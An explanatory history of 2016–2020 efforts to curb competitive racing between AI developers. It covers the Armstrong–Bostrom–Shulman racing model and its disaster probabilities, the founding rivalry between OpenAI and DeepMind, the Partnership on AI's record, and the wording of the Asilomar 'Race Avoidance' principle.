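# Commitments to reduce racing between AI developers, 2016–2020

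## What danger did a race between AI developers pose, and how could a promise reduce it?

Between 2016 and 2020, AI companies and researchers put forward four commitments that could reduce racing between developers of advanced AI. Racing is the pressure on competing developers to spend less on safety because the first to succeed gains most. Several large technology companies set up an association, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles from a 2017 conference in California, include a call for competing teams to cooperate on safety. In 2018 the laboratory OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safer project that came close to building advanced AI first. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, would have AI firms agree in advance to share extreme profits. None of the four became binding, though there are partial exceptions.

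The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody had built such a system when these commitments appeared, and very few organisations said openly that they meant to.

### The laboratories

The most prominent developer was DeepMind, an AI research company founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, describes DeepMind in 2015 as the leading AI company and the only major one explicitly trying to build AGI. Google also had a second research group, Google Brain, and Facebook had its own laboratory. Whatever their stated aims, these groups all hired from the same small pool of researchers.

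OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's lead. In the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would receive startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

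The conversation took place over dinner in July. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), it centred on whether a new AGI project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit.

Most of these emails became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, so the record is one that two hostile parties selected. It is still better evidence of motive than anything either side has written since. (The suit itself settled little about the founding. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.)

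The rivalry was intense from the day of the launch. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that the founding team now earned $275,000, and he listed what competitors were offering. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Musk told him to offer more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

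In January 2016, Musk received an email warning that OpenAI's plan to give away its research would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", apparently Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed, telling his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI.

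Brockman had taken a different tone in the correspondence in November 2015, when he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". A mathematical model of AI races from two years earlier represents this kind of difference between his attitude and Musk's as a number.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the model. The journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. The paper is short, and its model is deliberately crude.

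Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

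The payoffs depend on how teams feel about their rivals. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with enmity 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Brockman's email seems to reflect a low *e*, and Musk's seems to reflect one close to 1.

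The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, only ties with the least capable team taking none. When µ is higher, skipping precautions gives a team less of an advantage.

Cutting safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might get there by each reducing safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. No team in this model wants a disaster, and all value their own survival equally, so the danger comes from the structure of the contest.

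### A race between two teams

If two teams know each other's capability, with µ = 1, and one leads by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up's expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ from overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) from staying behind, which is the chance that the leader succeeds times what that success is worth to a loser. Overtaking stops being attractive once *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to the limit of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

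Suppose the lead is 0.2. At enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At enmity 0.5, the same leader can raise safety to 0.4, because the runner-up has less to gain from overtaking it.

A general figure requires averaging over all the leads that chance might produce. With two capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, small leads are more likely than large ones: the density of a lead Δ is 2(1 − Δ). Multiplying this by the risk at each lead, 1 − Δ/*e*, and integrating from 0 to *e* gives

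P(disaster) = *e* − *e*²/3.

The average risk of disaster is 2/3 at enmity 1 and 5/12, or about 0.42, at enmity 0.5. The paper's general formula, which covers any number of teams, gives the same values when *n* = 2 and µ = 1.

The paper also covers two other situations, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. Putting µ = 1 into its formulas gives these chances of disaster:

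| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

More teams increase the danger throughout the table, as one would expect, because the leader has a smaller lead in a crowded field. But elsewhere in the model, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

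Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind takes moderate precautions. If it knows it is weak, it has reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work.

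These percentages are not estimates of real danger. The model assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one, that all teams feel the same enmity and that the race happens once. Later papers have refined the model. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), for example, models two states and examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on how sharp the trade-off is and which state is ahead.

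The model also assumes that any safe success is equally good for the world and that enmity is just a preference the teams happen to have. This simplification matters more for the history of the four commitments, because OpenAI's founders saw things differently. OpenAI recounts in the same filing that during the 2017 quarrel over control, Sutskever told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", including one by Musk. If a winner could use a working AGI to rule everyone else, then hating to lose is partly a sensible judgement about the outcome. Removing it would require changing what the winner could do with the AGI, not just telling the teams to get along.

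### What a promise could change

In this model, a promise can reduce the danger by setting a minimum level of safety, removing a rival near the end of the race, or making losing less bad.

Armstrong and colleagues mention the floor only in passing, as an agreement that would let teams move away from the Nash equilibrium, but the example above can be extended to include it. If the two teams, at enmity 1, both promise a safety level of at least 0.5 and keep to it, the runner-up can no longer undercut that level, so the leader can choose 0.5 plus whatever lead it has. The chance of disaster then drops from 2/3 to 5/24, about 0.21. This improvement is fragile because the runner-up gets nothing by losing at enmity 1. If it lets its safety fall slightly below the promised 0.5, it wins, and its expected payoff rises from zero to almost one half.

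Removing a rival lowers the risk of disaster by reducing the number of teams. When capabilities are public, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 0.83 to 0.67 at enmity 1, and from 0.67 to 0.42 at enmity 0.5. If one of the last two teams withdraws, the race ends and the remaining team has no reason to skimp on safety. The paper identifies encouraging groups to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors.

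Making it less bad to lose means lowering enmity, *e*. In the two-team example, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 0.67 to 0.42. Lower enmity also reduces the incentive to break a promise of minimum safety. With a promised minimum of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the runner-up gains almost 0.5 by cheating at enmity 1 but only about 0.2 at enmity 0.5. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene making a similar point, that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits "disproportionately go to you". That reason weakens if everyone shares in the benefits whoever wins.

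The four commitments pull on different levers.

| Commitment | Date | Author | Kind of promise | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Membership of a standing forum | Trust between rivals (lower enmity), possibly a floor through shared practice |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Participants in a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Public endorsement of a list of principles | Floor under safety |
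| Assist clause in OpenAI's Charter | April 2018 | OpenAI | Conditional promise by one developer | Fewer rivals near the end |
| Windfall Clause | January 2020 | Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Proposed contract, for firms to sign before the profits exist | Better outcome for the loser |

The sorting is rough, and the Partnership is the hardest to place. The paper lists both building trust and sharing discoveries as ways to reduce enmity. But a forum in which competitors discuss their work may also show each of them how close the others are, and in the model that knowledge usually adds to the danger. The paper also notes that teams that keep their knowledge secret may find it harder to trust each other, and so harder to reach any agreement they need. In the table of probabilities, lower enmity reduces the danger more than secrecy does in some cases and less in others.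 Two teams at enmity 0.5 with everything public have a slightly lower probability of disaster (0.42) than two at enmity 1 that know nothing about each other (0.50). With five teams, full publicity at enmity 0.5 (0.67) is also safer than complete ignorance at enmity 1 (0.80), though five teams with the lower enmity and no knowledge of each other would be safer still. Whether a forum for rivals reduces the danger therefore depends on how much it lowers enmity, which the model cannot predict.

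### Binding promises and embarrassing ones

From here on, a binding promise is one that someone other than its maker can enforce through a court, a regulator or a contract. Many promises that are not binding still have some force, because a company that breaks a public pledge may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of governments. For small matters, the prospect of embarrassment is often enough to make a company keep its pledge.

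The model suggests why embarrassment might not be enough here. In the example with a floor of 0.5, the runner-up at enmity 1 gains almost half the value of building AGI safely by breaking its word. To deter it, embarrassment would have to do about that much harm to the runner-up. The expected prize was huge. In a 2020 remark that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, Altman said that success might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". Even if that is heavily exaggerated, a few weeks of hostile press would be a small loss compared with half the prize.

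OpenAI's early history has an example of each kind of promise. In November 2015 Musk insisted that the new laboratory announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, and he told his co-founders that he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI alleges, in a bitter lawsuit with Musk, that he never came close to honouring the pledge. If that account is right, he broke a promise that was public, specific and large.

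OpenAI was a nonprofit under Delaware law, so its directors had a legally binding duty to advance its stated charitable purpose, which was that AGI should benefit all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* stresses that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce this duty. Their power did not depend on OpenAI's consent or its concern for its reputation. However, the purpose is broad, and its wording barely addresses racing.

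Enforceability also depends on the right person acting in time. Musk's complaint reached a jury, but he lost because he had missed a three-year time limit. A promise that only a public official may enforce does little if the official never checks whether it is being kept, and a vague promise is hard for a judge to enforce. Outsiders cannot police some promises at all. When Conn asked the computer scientist Susan Craw about the Asilomar principle on race avoidance, Craw supported it but thought it would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle".

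### Whether talk of a race creates one

All of this assumes that there was a race, or soon would be. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race carries risks of its own. The dangers they examine include incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their concern was compatible with the commitments in this history. The paper shared a prize sponsored by the Partnership on AI, according to the *Best Paper Award* announcement from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh then directed.

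Several publications describe how talk of a race might do harm. Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), argues that once people frame research as fierce competition, they start to see ethical considerations as impediments and rivals as an outgroup that is easy to devalue. Chatham House (2023) similarly argues that a state may bypass its ethical rules altogether if it thinks an advantage is urgent enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races because it expects its opponent to race may cause the opponent to start, making the prediction come true. In the terms of the model, racing talk raises enmity and may bring in extra teams.

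OpenAI's founding fits this objection well. Altman reasoned that somebody would build AGI anyway and that it should not be Google. According to the open letter, only one major company was explicitly trying to build AGI at the time, and his reasoning led to a second. The founders could answer that they distrusted what the first company would do if it succeeded. The model leaves out this distrust, but the founders' belief about the race still preceded the new competitor.

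But the race between companies did not depend on talk of a race. Even Hagendorff, who faults the rhetoric, writes that an AI race has "long since established itself" in concrete practice. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also say that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, including competition for a limited pool of researchers. The emails support this, since the counteroffers and pay rises of December 2015 happened in private. A company that avoids the word "race" still has to decide how to respond when a rival is hiring its staff.

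The objection is stronger against talk of a race between countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms promoting the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, often as an argument against regulating them. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 and found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was pursuing an AGI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the contest between the United States and China largely a fiction and says the race to AGI that exists "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The four commitments mainly addressed those companies.

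The objection affects how such commitments should work, but it does not defeat the case for them. If expectations about rivals can start a race, changing those expectations can also slow it. *Against racing to AGI* holds that when one side refrains, its opponents become substantially less likely to race. For that to happen, the opponents must notice the restraint and believe that it will last. According to Conn, Musk said in 2017 that companies generally believed that if a competitor is racing toward AI and you are not, "they will crush you".

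## What did the Partnership on AI change between its founding companies?

The Partnership on AI gave researchers at rival companies an ongoing forum, and several of those companies later adopted practices it recommended. There is little evidence that it led any of the companies to slow down or take more precautions with their most powerful systems, and the founders did not state this as their purpose.

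### Who founded it and who joined

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, with its subsidiary DeepMind, announced the partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. In a press release reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised a nonprofit that would do research, recommend best practices and publish its work under an open licence. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reports that the idea grew out of conversations among the companies' scientists over the previous year or so. These conversations therefore began around the time Altman was worrying about DeepMind's counteroffers to his new team.

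Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, co-chaired the new body. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as Yann LeCun of Facebook, Greg Corrado of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon. All of them were closely involved in building AI, but none was a chief executive who could decide how fast a whole company would move.

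Apple joined on 27 January 2017 but counts as a founding member because it had worked with the group since before the launch. On the same day, the Partnership named six directors from outside the founding companies, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and the economist Jason Furman. All twelve directors had equal votes, according to the Partnership's statement in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). The bylaws require an even split of board seats between companies and nonprofits, and Google and DeepMind share one seat that rotates between them, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page.

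One of the six outside directors was Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit. OpenAI was therefore represented in the Partnership from January 2017, and the Partnership listed it as an existing partner when 22 more organisations joined that May. The new members included the Future of Humanity Institute, where the racing model came from. The 2017 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists both Amodei and Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, as directors. The two were thus on the same board about a year after Musk's anxious emails about DeepMind. The 2018 filing does not list Amodei.

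The search company Baidu became the Partnership's first Chinese member on 16 October 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018). Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said at the time that no comprehensive global conversation was possible unless China had a seat at the table. Baidu left in June 2020. *Baidu ends participation in AI alliance as US-China relations deteriorate* (2020) attributes the departure to politics, while Baidu cited financial pressures. According to IndiaAI, Baidu also said it was discussing renewing its membership, but it does not appear on the Partnership's latest list of partners.

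### What members agreed to

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold." Most concern the public: listening to people outside the industry, protecting privacy, respecting human rights and building systems that people can understand. The third commits members to open research and dialogue on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI.

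The eighth tenet bears most directly on relations between rivals. Members strive for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers". The sixth includes a promise to work towards AI that is robust, reliable and trustworthy and that "operates within secure constraints". None of the eight tenets mentions a race, competition between companies or the speed of development.

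It is hard to say what would break these commitments. A company that tried to hire away a rival's entire research team might be violating a culture of cooperation, or it might just be recruiting. The promise about safety is similarly unclear because it sets no minimum level of precaution. In the racing model, a minimum level of safety helps only if teams can tell when someone has fallen below it.

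Joining was easy for a large company. An organisation applied, the board voted, and a company then made an annual charitable contribution. The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018) reported that membership required no legally binding promises. The Partnership's public account of its governance describes how members join but contains no procedure for sanctioning or expelling one that ignores the tenets. Any such case would have come before a board on which the founding companies held half the votes.

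The founders pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The Partnership does not state the size of the annual contribution. Its tax filings show total income, from companies and foundations together, of about $7.5 million in 2017, $10.2 million in 2018 and $6.1 million in 2019. The 2019 figure would have paid for about five researchers at the salary Facebook verbally offered one researcher in early 2016. No company was likely to slow down to protect an investment of that size.

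The Partnership also classed its main corporate funding as gifts with no conditions, and it kept directors out of decisions about the content of individual projects. These rules protected its staff from pressure by the companies but gave the staff no power over the companies.

The founders wrote in the 2016 press release that the organisation "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This mattered for racing because a law can bind an unwilling company, and a forum that does not lobby cannot ask for one. The position softened over time. In a statement to Congress, Lyons repeated that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but offered it as a resource to policymakers. The Partnership held its first policy forum in 2023, and in 2025 it contributed to the drafting of a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. This is the closest it has come to a binding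 rule, though the authority behind that rule is the EU's.

### How a forum might slow a race

Nobody at the Partnership seems to have published a step-by-step account of how it could ease racing, but one is easy to construct. Researchers at rival companies meet regularly and learn what the others intend, so they have to guess less. If they come to trust each other, they become less hostile. They may also agree on good practice. A company that wants to test its systems for longer may decide not to because it fears that others will release theirs first. It has less reason to fear this if every company runs the same tests.

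Patrick Lin, a professor at California Polytechnic State University, made a version of this argument to the Future of Life Institute (2017). He thought a culture of cooperation would help researchers avoid a race but would also accelerate research, which weakens the hope that cooperation will leave more time for safety work. He also doubted that there was an AI community to bring together, since the field was made up of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no shared identity.

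Shared practice, the last part of the route, has the most demanding conditions. It restrains companies only if they have to give something up to follow it, and each company has to be able to see whether the others are following it. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on. The founders made a good start on visibility when they promised, according to eWeek, to publish details of all their discussions and meetings. Four years later, VentureBeat (2020) found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

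### Whether the founders had racing in mind

The founders' statements at the launch do not mention a race to build AI. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote about a forum for open discussion and "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies". This aim of contact between rivals fits the first step of the route above, but he tied it to difficult ethical questions in the field, not to the pace of work. Herbrich spoke of improving customer trust. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, gave the less flattering explanation that the companies wanted, at least in part, to defuse public fears about AI.

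Horvitz came closest to describing a race. He told Xconomy that a company with slightly better algorithms gets much more attention, and that this was "fuel for the AI industry to work harder and better and faster". Research on the social and ethical consequences had not kept up, and Xconomy reports that he saw this gap as part of the impetus for the Partnership. He described one half of the racing problem, that competition speeds everyone up, but did not say that it was leading companies to cut corners on safety. The Partnership was meant to help the ethical research catch up and had no mandate to slow the companies down.

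Even Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the racing model, did not mention racing in his comment for the launch. He called it encouraging that technology leaders would have a forum to share best practices and discuss responsible innovation.

Three members of the Partnership's staff, including the research director Peter Eckersley, were later listed as participants in a report on cooperation over AGI, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019). But staff interest in 2019 is little evidence that the five companies founded the Partnership in 2016 to slow the race.

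### What it produced on safety

The Partnership started slowly. By October 2018 it had working groups on several subjects, including safety-critical AI, but The Verge reported that none had yet published any research.

The Partnership's most technical safety work was SafeLife, which Eckersley and his colleague Carroll Wainwright released in 2019. It tests AI agents with puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells on a grid grow, move and die out. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and researchers measure how much else it disturbs. This matters because a system that pursues only one goal can do damage that nobody thought to forbid. But SafeLife was a tool for researchers, and no company had to pass it before releasing anything. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first decade, does not include it.

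In 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Companies can use it to learn from each other's mistakes, but it works just as well if they don't trust each other.

The 2021 publication norms addressed how open researchers should be about work that others might misuse, a question that had divided OpenAI and DeepMind from the start. According to the timeline, Meta (formerly Facebook) cited these norms in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. This is some evidence that a founding member used the norms, but it would be stronger if the Partnership had also said what Meta did differently as a result.

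The work most relevant to racing was the 2023 *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and by then several members were competing to build them. The guidance recommended precautions based on how capable a model was and how openly its developer released it. If the leading developers had all followed it and checked on one another, it could have set a minimum standard for safety. The timeline lists companies that adopted or cited some of the Partnership's other recommendations, but none for this guidance. The Partnership did publish a progress report in 2025 on how developers document the effects of their models after release.

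Members took up other recommendations more readily. DeepMind adopted the Partnership's advice on hiring the workers who label and clean training data. By 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had reported on how they applied the Partnership's framework for synthetic media. Synthetic media are images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. Google later contributed a case study. The Partnership also credits conversations at its 2019 meeting with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate group that works on ways to show where a piece of media came from.

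All of these claims come from the Partnership, which has an interest in making them. If they are right, contact between rivals led to shared practices, and some of the companies reported on their own conduct. But a laboratory can label its synthetic images and treat its data workers better without giving up much of its lead, whereas it could lose that lead by delaying a new model by six months. The Partnership's success with these practices is therefore weak evidence that it could get companies to adopt ones that threaten their lead.

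### Access Now's resignation

In October 2020, Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) after about a year as a member. When it joined, it had written that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to accompany them. In its resignation letter, Access Now politely acknowledged the conversations it had enjoyed, but wrote that "we did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It added that the Partnership had not encouraged companies to consult civil society systematically, and that the role of groups like itself was shrinking.

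Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership over policy. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, while the Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a position on whether anyone should use it. The Partnership's members were unlikely to agree on a position. Amazon and Microsoft, both founding members, were among the best-known vendors of the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union and other members were campaigning against it.

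Lyons answered in an interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said that members' involvement had already led to some "incremental choices", and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership had overseen. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally, but she declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

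Her request for more time was reasonable, and some of the adoptions described above did come later. Her unnamed examples are harder to accept, because rivals cannot see a change that a company makes in private and so have no reason to relax.

Access Now's letter is also limited as evidence about racing. Access Now was complaining about surveillance and consultation, and it could not have known whether researchers at DeepMind and Microsoft had come to trust each other. But it was an insider that looked for changes in corporate behaviour and did not find them. Lyons told VentureBeat in the same interview that the Partnership had no research or steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, an issue close to the fear that had first set OpenAI against Google.

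### The Partnership in its tenth year

By its tenth anniversary in 2026, the Partnership had grown from five companies to about 140 partners. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists Apple, OpenAI and all the founding companies, alongside universities, foundations, broadcasters and UN agencies. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which both joined in 2017, are no longer listed. Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the rest.

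Two of the main American developers of advanced AI are also absent: Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, and Musk's company xAI. A forum can hardly build trust between competitors that do not attend it. Since 2023, several leading developers have also had their own smaller body for the safety of the most advanced models, the Frontier Model Forum.

The Partnership still works on safety. Its recent publications include a framework for deciding when developers should monitor AI agents in real time for failures, and a study of the organisations that check whether AI systems perform as claimed. But it now works on many other subjects too, and its plan for 2027 to 2031 concentrates on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

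For its second decade, the Partnership has promised "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". It is setting up a public Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can list what they have done, and an annual report that will assess whether those actions have had real effects. A working group that includes non-members will guide the report's methods. The Hub and report could supply some of the visibility that the Partnership has lacked since 2016, although organisations will enter their own records in the Hub and take part by invitation.

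## What did the Asilomar principles ask of competing teams?

Unlike the Partnership's tenets, the Asilomar AI Principles addressed racing directly. Principle 5 asked teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. However, it set no standard for judging whether a team had complied, and the researchers who signed the principles did so as individuals, not on behalf of the companies that employed them.

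### How the principles were made

The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held the invitation-only conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, counts 150 participants, including Musk, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company. Some of the participants were therefore competing with each other.

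The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. Before the meeting, the organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology and condensed it into a set of principles. They surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, adding some principles and, in several cases, producing competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone present about every version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

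Such a high threshold favours wording that almost nobody objects to. If all 150 people answered the survey, 16 dissenters could block a principle. A principle that specified a test, a deadline or a penalty would probably have had at least that many opponents.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, called most of the proposed principles "generic platitudes" in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He found it hilarious to watch a group of geniuses debate them. Some participants rolled their eyes at the exercise, while he heard that others got so invested that they nearly came to blows.

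The discussion of racing was more substantial. Alexander reports that some of the lawyers and political scientists were thinking about a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), in which closely matched teams would probably skip safety testing. He thought this suggested a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. The participants were mostly American and European, and some were well connected in their governments, but they realised they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. Alexander ended by asking any Chinese or Russian AI scientists reading to get in touch.

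Alexander's argument mainly supported regulation, because most of the leading laboratories in 2017 were in the United States or, like DeepMind, belonged to an American company. Under Principle 5, the teams would instead resolve the problem among themselves.

### Who signed

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). By June 2023 there were 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) still listed the same total more than two years later, so signing had apparently stopped. Because anyone could add a name online, the total is less informative than the identity of the signatories.

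The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists endorsements of the principles from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. The signers included Hassabis, Musk, Jeff Dean of Google and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in the field. Hassabis ran DeepMind and could influence how fast it moved, but most of the other researchers on the list had no such power over their employers.

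Signing could still reassure a rival. If Hassabis knows that OpenAI's leaders object to cutting corners, and they know the same about him, each side has slightly less reason to expect the other to do it. Alexander saw something like this happen with research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". But signing required no sacrifice, and a company planning to cut corners would have had every reason to let its researchers sign.

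### The wording of Principle 5

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance," reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The word "teams" covers nearly everyone who builds AI, from a university group to DeepMind. Principle 5 does not single out the leading teams, although their conduct matters most in the racing model. It also does not specify who decides for a team. Every researcher in a company might agree with the principle and still have to work towards a release date that a manager chose.

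The drafters used "should" for racing, as they usually did in the list, but chose the stronger "must" in three other principles. Principle 13 uses it to protect people's liberty when AI processes their personal data, Principle 21 to require planning against catastrophic risks, and Principle 22 to require "strict safety and control measures" for AI that rapidly improves or copies itself.

A laboratory that only keeps its own standards high does not "actively cooperate" with anyone. It would need to do something with a rival, such as sharing the results of safety tests or agreeing to wait until both have finished testing. Telling a rival when a system will be ready gives away much more than sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, which may give away very little. An agreement to wait may also conflict with antitrust law.

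"Corner-cutting" refers to skipping precautions, so two companies could develop AI as fast as they liked without violating Principle 5, provided that both took the precautions they ought to. In the terms of the racing model, this is a minimum level of safety, but Principle 5 does not specify that level. Its meaning therefore depends on the "safety standards" that teams are supposed to follow.

In January 2017 hardly any standards applied to general-purpose learning systems. Engineers had detailed standards for the software in cars and aircraft, but none of these covered how a laboratory should test a general-purpose learning system before releasing it. The main international standards bodies set up their joint committee on AI only later that year. The field did have other lists of principles. Lin, who signed the Asilomar principles, told the Future of Life Institute that Stanford, the White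 House and the engineering association IEEE had all published their own, and he valued the Asilomar list as a way of consolidating them. He also said it would take work to clarify the principles.

The phrase "safety standards" in Principle 5 could also refer to each team's own standards. Under that reading, a company that had promised almost nothing could hardly violate the principle, while a very careful company that dropped one test would violate it, even if it remained the safest in the field. Principle 6 calls for AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their working life, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but it does not define what counts as safe, so it does not settle which standards Principle 5 means.

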